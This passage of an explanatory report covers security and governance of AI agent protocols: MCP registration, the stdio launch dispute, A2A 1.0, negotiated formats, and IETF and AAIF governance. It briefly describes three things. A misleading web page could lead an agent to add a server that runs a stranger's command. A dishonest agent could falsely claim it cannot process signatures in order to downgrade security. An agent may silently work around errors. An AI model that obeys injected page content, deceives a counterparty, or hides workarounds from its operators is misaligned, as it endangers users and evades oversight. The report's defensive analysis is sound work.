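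BGP shows that the penalty for an error must be proportionate. Its standard once required a router to end its whole session with a neighbour after one malformed announcement. Many operators avoided this by treating only the affected route as withdrawn, and a later standard adopted their practice. The advice also depends on developers being able to update their software, which they cannot do on many devices. The Internet Architecture Board published the document but did not approve it unanimously, because some engineers doubted that it applied so broadly.

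Language models make tolerating faulty messages much easier, and so more dangerous. Suppose a shipper's software sends the freight service a load's weight as "800" with no unit. Ordinary software would reject the message. A model might reasonably guess kilograms, and the booking would succeed. If the shipper meant pounds, it would not learn of its mistake, and a later model might guess differently. The freight service should reject the message and name the missing field. The shipper's agent can then correct it, which takes far less work than having a programmer do so.

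### Replacing MCP's client registration

The March 2025 version of MCP added OAuth as an optional way for servers to control access. Before a client can ask for a token, the authorization server needs a record of what the client is and where to send the user after approval. A person can register each client by hand, but MCP clients may connect to thousands of servers that their developers have never heard of.

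MCP therefore relied on Dynamic Client Registration, in which the client submits its own details and immediately receives an identifier. Anyone who ran an MCP server with authorization had to implement this process correctly, and many lacked the expertise. This helps explain why 96.6% of tested servers had flaws. Bucknall and colleagues note that some of these flaws let an attacker intercept an authorization code, the temporary value that a client exchanges for a token.

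In the November 2025 version, the preferred way to identify a client is a Client ID Metadata Document. The client's developer publishes a file with the client's details, and the file's web address becomes the client's identifier. The authorization server fetches the file, so it no longer has to create and store a record for every unknown client. Because the developer controls the web address, the server also has something to check.

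MCP kept the old method as a fallback, which is riskier than the browsers' retries were. An attacker had to be on the path between browser and server to exploit the retries, but can connect directly to any MCP server that still offers the old method and use it, even if every honest client has moved to the new one. A server therefore gets the full benefit of the new method only when its operator turns the old one off.

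### The dispute over launching local servers

The dispute between OX Security and Anthropic concerned MCP servers that run on the user's own computer. They exchange messages with the client through standard input and output, a method MCP calls stdio. The client starts each one with a command like this from its configuration file:

```
"stock": { "command": "python", "args": ["stock_server.py"] }
```

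In April 2026, OX objected that clients run such commands without checking them, and proposed requiring manifests. Anthropic replied that MCP treats client configurations as trusted, and MCP's maintainers then clarified this in their security policy.

The reply is convincing where only the user can change the file, because an attacker who can already edit a user's files can often do damage without MCP. The reply is weaker where the configuration comes from elsewhere, such as a shared software project, or where an agent can edit the file. In the latter case, a misleading web page might lead the agent to add a server, and the client would run a stranger's command.

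OX's fix would have broken every existing stdio server at once, so it amounted to a flag day for tens of thousands of programs with no common owner. Client developers would also have had to implement the checks. Parallel operation would have been more practical. Clients could require manifests for newly added servers. For each existing server, they could ask the user to approve the exact command once, then block the server if the command changes. Users would still have to spot malicious commands already in the file, but this approach would stop later changes without breaking servers that work today.

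### A2A 1.0 and the end of MCP sessions

A2A's developers chose to break compatibility when they released version 1.0. Earlier versions labelled each part of a message with its kind. In 1.0 the name of the field shows the kind, and task states have longer names:

```
Before:   { "kind": "text", "text": "Collect 40 chairs" }
          "state": "working"
1.0:      { "text": "Collect 40 chairs" }
          "state": "TASK_STATE_WORKING"
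```

An old client that looks for `kind` will not find it. If the client also treats an unknown state as a failure, it might book a second lorry while the first is on its way. A2A also changed the names of its operations and the way an Agent Card lists its addresses.

The development kits offer a mode that handles both 1.0 and the previous version, 0.3. But Ghumare points out that the six kits do not update together. The JavaScript kit reached 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification was final. A haulier that supported only 1.0 from March would have lost any customer whose agent used that kit, so operators should plan for whichever of their partners' kits is slowest to update.

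MCP's removal of sessions in July 2026 was another incompatible change. A server that kept a half-finished booking in a session now needs a different way to find it, such as a booking reference in each request. In return, any copy of a server can answer any request.

The change also affected people who were building on MCP. At the IETF meeting in Vienna that month, engineers proposed a new layer to manage sessions between agents. The IETF minutes record that Maxwell Gerber asked how this layer would work with MCP once MCP no longer had sessions. Jonathan Rosenberg took MCP's difficulties with sessions as evidence that a new protocol was needed. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild their software on such a protocol, and Dan Druta wanted the group's charter to calm fears of having to "rip and replace" existing systems.

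### Formats that agents negotiate for themselves

Perhaps agents could avoid these migrations by agreeing on formats in natural language, as they do in Agora, which Samuele Marro and colleagues at Oxford proposed in 2024. Agents use natural language for rare requests. If two agents expect to exchange many similar messages, they write a document that defines a format, and each has its model write code to handle that format. Later messages include a hash of the document, a short fingerprint that shows which format they follow. If no code fits a message, the agents can return to natural language.

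This removes one cause of ossification. TLS developers needed years to update faulty servers, whereas an agent might write and test new code in minutes. But an agent can only change its own code, and the lorry database, the company's gateway and the accounting system may all depend on the old format. A popular format would also attract more users, because reusing it is easier than negotiating another, and it would become harder to change as they came to depend on it. TLS had been in use for about 20 years when its unused features caused trouble, and Agora is far too new to show whether it would have the same problem.

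Ambiguity is a more immediate problem. Two agents might agree on a field called "deliver by" with the value "Friday", then write code that counts a Friday afternoon delivery as late in one system and on time in the other. They could catch such mismatches by exchanging test cases before the first real order, but only in the cases they think to test.

Negotiation also gives an attacker a new way to downgrade security. A dishonest haulier's agent might claim that its system cannot process signatures today and propose a format without them. The defence TLS 1.3 uses against downgrades would not help here. TLS 1.3 calculates its keys partly from the negotiation messages, so the two sides will notice if a third party alters them, but in this case the dishonest party is one of the two sides. The operator should enforce the security requirements in software and let the agents negotiate only the rest.

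The direct cost of negotiating separate formats may be small. Suppose it costs €0.02 to have a model interpret a booking and €0.50 to negotiate a format, and that running the resulting code costs almost nothing. The format pays for itself after 25 bookings. If 20 firms each negotiated a format with the same 50 hauliers, the 1,000 formats would cost €500. But if a person spent an hour checking each format, the checks would take 1,000 hours. With a single shared format, each of the 70 companies would need to check only its own software.

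Auditors would face the same burden after a dispute. The hash identifies the document the agents agreed on, if somebody kept a copy, but it does not record how each agent's code interpreted that document, so both firms would also have to store every version of the code. Negotiated formats therefore suit unusual, low-risk exchanges between two firms better than payments, permissions or orders that pass through several companies.

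### Retiring an unsafe feature

If attackers are already exploiting a feature and few people need it, its maintainers should remove it at once, as browser makers did with SSL 3.0. Otherwise, they can follow the steps below, which use MCP's old registration method as an example.

1. Measure who still uses it. Servers can log each registration by method and client, so that the maintainers know whom they would cut off.
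2. Close it to newcomers. The kits would stop offering the old method in new projects. IETF's *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* takes this approach with TLS 1.2, which existing protocols may keep using.
3. Announce an end date, and state who can postpone it and on what evidence.
4. Warn the operators directly, because an agent may work around an error without telling anyone. Then switch the method off for an hour, and later for a day, to find the operators who missed the warnings.
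5. Disable it by default on the end date. An operator who still needs it can turn it on for named clients until a fixed date, but no client should fall back to it automatically after an error.
6. Delete the code once the last exception expires, and keep an error message that tells late clients which method to use instead.

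## Choosing who sets and enforces the rules

Writing a specification, refusing service and compelling compliance by law are separate powers that different parties can hold. For example, MCP's maintainers can delete the old registration method from the specification, but servers may go on offering it until the large agent platforms refuse to connect to them or a government makes their operators stop.

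| Power | On the internet | Among agents |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | The IETF, for most protocols | The maintainers of MCP and A2A, which both belong to the AAIF |
| Refusing service | Mailbox providers, browser makers, networks that drop invalid routes | Agent platforms, registries, and services that agents want to use |
| Compelling compliance by law | Each government, within its borders | Each government, within its borders |

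Companies can enforce a rule by refusing service, even when the specification doesn't require it. Microsoft makes large senders pass both SPF and DKIM, although the email standard requires only one. Without that power, a rule is harder to enforce even when a standards body recommends it. The IETF recommended source address filtering in 2000, but nobody could refuse service to the networks that ignored it.

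One company can also hold two of these powers. Google pays engineers who write IETF standards, and it runs Gmail and Chrome. The overlap is greater among agents, because Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have seats on the AAIF's board and sell agent software that could refuse connections. Cloudflare, which blocks AI crawlers from the websites it protects, has a seat too.

### How the IETF chooses its leaders

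The IETF has no members, and anyone can join the working groups that write its standards. Each group's chairs judge when it has reached rough consensus, sometimes by asking people to hum, and must make sure objections get an answer. The Internet Engineering Steering Group then gives each standard final approval.

At the IETF, a nominating committee fills the steering group and most other senior posts. Its ten members are drawn at random each year from eligible volunteers. One way to qualify is to have attended three of the last five meetings. Most leaders serve two-year terms. If 20 eligible participants sign a petition against a leader, the IETF draws a recall committee in the same way, and three quarters of that committee can remove the leader.

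Drawing the committee at random makes it hard for one company to choose the leadership, but the committee will still resemble the pool of volunteers. If 70% of the volunteers worked for large technology firms, a committee of ten would have seven members from those firms on average.

Companies do find it easier to take part. Bucknall and colleagues note that participants formally act as individuals, yet firms employ some of them to work on standards full-time, and contributors from a handful of companies proposed many of the key protocols. They cite an analysis which found that the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of draft standards from 2010 to 2019. Other critics describe confrontational working habits that keep non-profit organisations away. A few thousand people, who are not representative of the public, make decisions for billions of users.

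### Eight seats and two lifetime appointments

The AAIF sells membership in four tiers. Its eight platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The charter caps the number at eight, and the same eight have held those places since the foundation launched in December 2025. Each appoints one person to the governing board, which controls the budget and reviews new projects. The gold members share one seat on the board, and the silver and associate members have none. Only platinum members have seats on the committee that oversees technical direction.

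MCP keeps its own leadership inside the foundation. Two lead maintainers have ultimate authority over the protocol, and six core maintainers under them make the technical decisions. Each of them currently works for one of the eight platinum companies. One lead maintainer also chairs the AAIF's technical committee.

| | IETF | AAIF | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the leaders | A committee drawn at random from active participants | Eight companies appoint one each, and the gold members share one | The founders lead, and others join by invitation |
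| How long they hold power | Mostly two-year terms | The eight companies have no end date | Life, for lead maintainers |
| How the community can remove them | Petition and recall committee | It cannot | It cannot |
| Who controls changes to the rules | Participants, through published RFCs | Three companies can veto changes for three years | Only lead maintainers can propose them |

The three companies with a veto are Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, which gave the AAIF its first projects. During a three-year startup period, any of them can block a charter amendment, a new policy, an extra platinum seat or another project. If each independently had a 20% chance of objecting to a given proposal, only 51% of proposals (0.8<sup>3</sup>) would get past all three.

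Belonging to the Linux Foundation does not require any of these arrangements. Bucknall and colleagues compared the AAIF with two other foundations under it and found that neither has the cap or the startup veto. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation gives its silver members up to three board seats and has a separate board for companies that use its software without selling it. Active contributors to Kubernetes, one of its projects, elect that project's seven-member steering committee to two-year terms. PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, has a leader for life as MCP does, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove that person.

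When A2A joined in August 2026, its announcement promised neutral governance and protection from a single vendor's constraints. The second promise is reasonable, since no company controls the board alone. But a haulier in Lyon that depends on A2A could at best buy a share in the board's one gold seat.

### What a small group can do quickly

Concentrated authority has advantages for security. Two people who agree that a weakness is urgent can change MCP's specification and have the official kits updated to match. MCP's maintainers replaced its preferred registration method within eight months, while email engineers have spent a decade looking for a way to authenticate forwarded mail. A small group can also keep a fast-growing protocol coherent, which is MCP's stated reason for limiting the number of core maintainers.

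The same people could delay a fix that would cost their employers money, or favour features that suit their employers' products. Bucknall and colleagues do not claim that anyone has done this. The maintainers had the authority to require manifests for local servers and chose not to. That decision may have been right, but the users who bore the remaining risk had no vote in it.

Only the AAIF's startup veto has an end date, which weakens the defense that the arrangement is temporary. Unhappy developers could copy the open-source code and start a rival, but most of the companies that could back one already support MCP. Bucknall and colleagues also cite the political scientist Schmidt's argument that a closed or unaccountable process can make people reject even good results. A firm has reason to resist a security rule if it suspects its competitors designed the rule to hurt it.

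A protocol can get some of the speed without permanent control. The 20 firms in the freight service could let a small technical team impose an urgent security fix at once, which would lapse after 90 days unless most of the firms confirmed it. If the team misused this power to favour one firm, the others could let the fix lapse. The firms would vote on ordinary changes before they took effect. They would also need a rule to stop the team from simply reissuing a lapsed fix, and some of the team's members should come from firms that would have to pay for the fixes.

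### What the defeat of OSI shows

In the 1980s, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a rival to TCP/IP, had far stronger official support. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the international telephone standards body developed OSI as a complete family of network protocols. The European Community, national telephone administrations, IBM and Digital Equipment Corporation endorsed it.

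OSI's committees, made up of national delegations, tried to finish a full specification before anyone built it. Each delegation had interests to protect, and their compromises made the specification so complex that different companies' products had trouble working together. The IETF instead expected a proposal to come with working software, and revised the proposal as people used it. In 1992, David Clark described this approach as rejecting "kings, presidents and voting" and believing in "rough consensus and running code".

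By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were arranging their own work by email over TCP/IP. The World Wide Web then brought TCP/IP so many users that replacing it became practically impossible. American and European requirements to use OSI faded away.

OSI's loss to TCP/IP is good evidence that a committee still perfecting a specification can lose to a working system. But it is only one case, and TCP/IP had other advantages. The US Defense Department funded it and ordered the ARPANET's hosts to adopt it, so government authority also contributed to its success. TCP/IP also had users first, and network effects might have protected it even from a simpler OSI.

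TCP/IP beat OSI while it still had the security flaws that Bellovin described in 1989, so OSI's defeat does not show that quick, informal standards are secure. The OSI work also produced X.509, the format of the certificates that secure HTTPS. The history does not support closed control either, since the IETF was founded in 1986 and was open to anyone within two years.

Among agent protocols, MCP and A2A already have the working software and the users. The International Telecommunication Union and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology have begun writing agent standards, but they and the IETF risk arriving as late as OSI did.

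### The IETF's year of meetings on agents

In *Agentic AI communications* (IETF, January 2026), Cullen Jennings of Cisco made the case for the IETF, arguing that agents from different organisations need common ways to find each other, share context and limit permissions. A standards body takes input from many vendors, so its standards are usually adopted more widely than a single vendor's. An earlier informal meeting on the subject in Montreal drew 125 people in person and about as many online.

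In March, engineers in Shenzhen voted 100 to 43 to keep coordinating work on agents, according to IETF's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (CATALIST)* (2026). Several speakers wanted a definition of "agent" or some concrete uses first. David Schinazi said the IETF was good at focused work on a particular problem but not at paradigm shifts.

The July session in Vienna was meant to test whether a working group was justified. Wood (2026), in *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna*, explains that such a session looks for enough consensus, enough energy and a tight enough scope. Engineers from Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba proposed a group called agentproto. It would write a protocol for managing sessions between agents, underneath MCP and A2A, and a framework showing how that protocol fits with existing work on identity and discovery. The draft IETF minutes give these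 results from a show of hands:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place for this work? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

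The votes on scope and on forming a group look contradictory. If the same 210 people were present for both, at least 68 voted for the charter but rejected its scope. They probably wanted a group and expected to correct the charter later. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the proposers, warned against confusing "correct" with "complete". The vote was not binding, and the chairs took the question to a mailing list.

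The last row may matter more, because an organisation that relies on running code found 137 people willing to write or review documents but only 42 willing to build the protocols. The gap overstates the problem, since some attendees do not write software for a living, but a standard with few implementers can fail as OSI did.

The main objections were about whether the proposed layer was needed. Mark Nottingham asked why building context management into the protocol was better than leaving it to the endpoints, a question close to the end-to-end argument of 1984. Richard Barnes thought the problem looked like one for applications to solve and asked for an example of such a layer working in a simpler setting. Parisa Foroughi pointed out that A2A already has an identifier that agents working towards the same goal can share.

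Others accepted that something was missing but wanted to do less. Brian Trammell asked for the smallest set of features that would make the new part work. Stephen Farrell suggested dropping the framework and waiting for someone else to produce a proof of concept, and Eliot Lear recalled an earlier framework that arguably nobody ever deployed. Ted Hardie instead wanted the framework to come first and the charter to be rewritten around passing context between parties. Altanai Bisht objected that the charter excluded the security of agents' behaviour, since the protocol could at least carry signals that help applications detect misuse.

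Even a well-designed group would have limited power over the protocols already in use. According to the IETF slides for the session, the group could coordinate with MCP and A2A but not direct them. Encouragingly, Dapeng Liu reported that someone from MCP had proposed a change to the charter.

A narrower effort, a group for finding agents, moved ahead first. IETF's *WG Review* (2026) invited comments on it until 31 August, and the approved charter, IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), is dated 22 October. The group will define how a client that knows an organisation's name can find its agents and the protocols they use. The charter excludes searching the wider internet, ranking agents by ability, managing their identities and judging whether to trust them. The furniture maker could use the result to find the agents at haulier.example, but not to find a haulier with a lorry free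 on Friday.

That charter also lists agentproto among the groups to coordinate with, so the IETF evidently still expected work on it, but this doesn't show that agentproto had its own charter. In the nine months after Jennings's article, A2A released version 1.0 and joined the AAIF, and MCP removed sessions.

The IETF met again in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. The agenda includes a session on auditing and lists agentproto as related work. It sets aside time to distinguish audits from ordinary logs, hear about uses in companies and by individuals, and discuss a possible charter. The subject is close to Naveed Ihsanullah's question in July about who remains responsible for an agent after its credentials expire. But the session was for deciding what to work on, and speakers could not present solutions.

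### What governments can require

Governments can impose rules on firms that no gatekeeper turns away, but so far most public work on agent protocols is voluntary. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative aims to promote trusted adoption of agents and secure American dominance in the technology. It works with the companies that write the protocols, and Bucknall and colleagues see this as recognition that a standard can arise outside official bodies. NIST cannot fine anyone for ignoring its advice. The advice would become binding only if a purchasing rule or a law required it, as a federal rule did for HTTPS on government websites.

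Routing security offers a precedent for going further. In June 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed that broadband providers write plans for securing BGP and update them every year. The nine largest would have filed their plans with the commission and published quarterly figures on their use of RPKI. The plans would have covered signing records for the providers' own addresses and rejecting invalid routes.

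This approach suits the incentive problem in routing because a regulator can demand filtering that a provider's own customers have little reason to ask for. Asking for a plan also lets engineers choose the method, and nine firms are far easier to supervise than thousands. But because the approach requires a plan rather than the filtering itself, a provider might report slow progress every year and still comply.

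The commission's powers were also uncertain. In January 2025 a federal appeals court rejected its classification of broadband as a telecommunications service, one of the legal grounds for the proposal. An American rule could have made American providers reject Pakistan Telecom's false route in 2008, but it would not have bound Pakistan Telecom itself.

A government could apply the same idea to agents by requiring the largest platforms to publish what share of their connections use MCP's optional authorization. It could then use those figures to decide whether to make authorization compulsory. Writing today's registration method into law would be riskier, because MCP has already replaced its preferred method once.

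### Which rules each kind of network can enforce

Reid and colleagues' report for the Australian government sorts multi-agent systems into three tiers by how much governance their agents share, judging each system by the interacting pair that shares the least. The tiers help show who can enforce a given rule.

| Tier | Example | Basis for trust | What can be enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The furniture maker's own agents | One organisation set them all up | Choice of model, spending limits, message formats, which agent checks the whole job |
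| Federated governance | The freight service and its 20 firms | A shared agreement or an intermediary | Request limits, signed orders, deposits, suspension |
| Open environment | Agents of strangers on the public internet | Verification, or none | Whatever each recipient checks for itself, plus gatekeepers' rules and the law |

Reid and colleagues give an example of a rule that one organisation can impose alone. An employee asks a company chatbot for flights to a conference, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as ordinary text. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the company makes its agents use a form with a field for the departure airport, the booking agent detects the empty field and asks for the airport. The company needs nobody else's consent because it controls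 both agents.

The freight service cannot rewrite its members' agents, but it can reject an incomplete form. It cannot enforce rules against behavior it cannot observe, such as selling customers' addresses.

In an open environment, people can voluntarily adopt shared standards and build public infrastructure to support them. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance. Much of the internet works this way, including route checking with RPKI. Such a system can become fairly strict without a central authority, but only after enough large participants choose to enforce its standards.

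A firm can enter a less controlled tier by accident. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built to serve human customers changes when a customer sends an agent instead. The furniture maker might test its sales agent as part of a system it governs alone, then find the agent negotiating with software that nobody at the firm has examined.

The same rule therefore has to be enforced differently in each tier. The furniture maker can change its own agents' settings to require signatures on all orders, and the freight service can reject unsigned orders from its members, but neither can make a stranger's agent sign. Until a large platform refuses unsigned orders or a law requires signatures, the furniture maker can only turn away strangers it cannot verify or limit what its agent may agree to with them.
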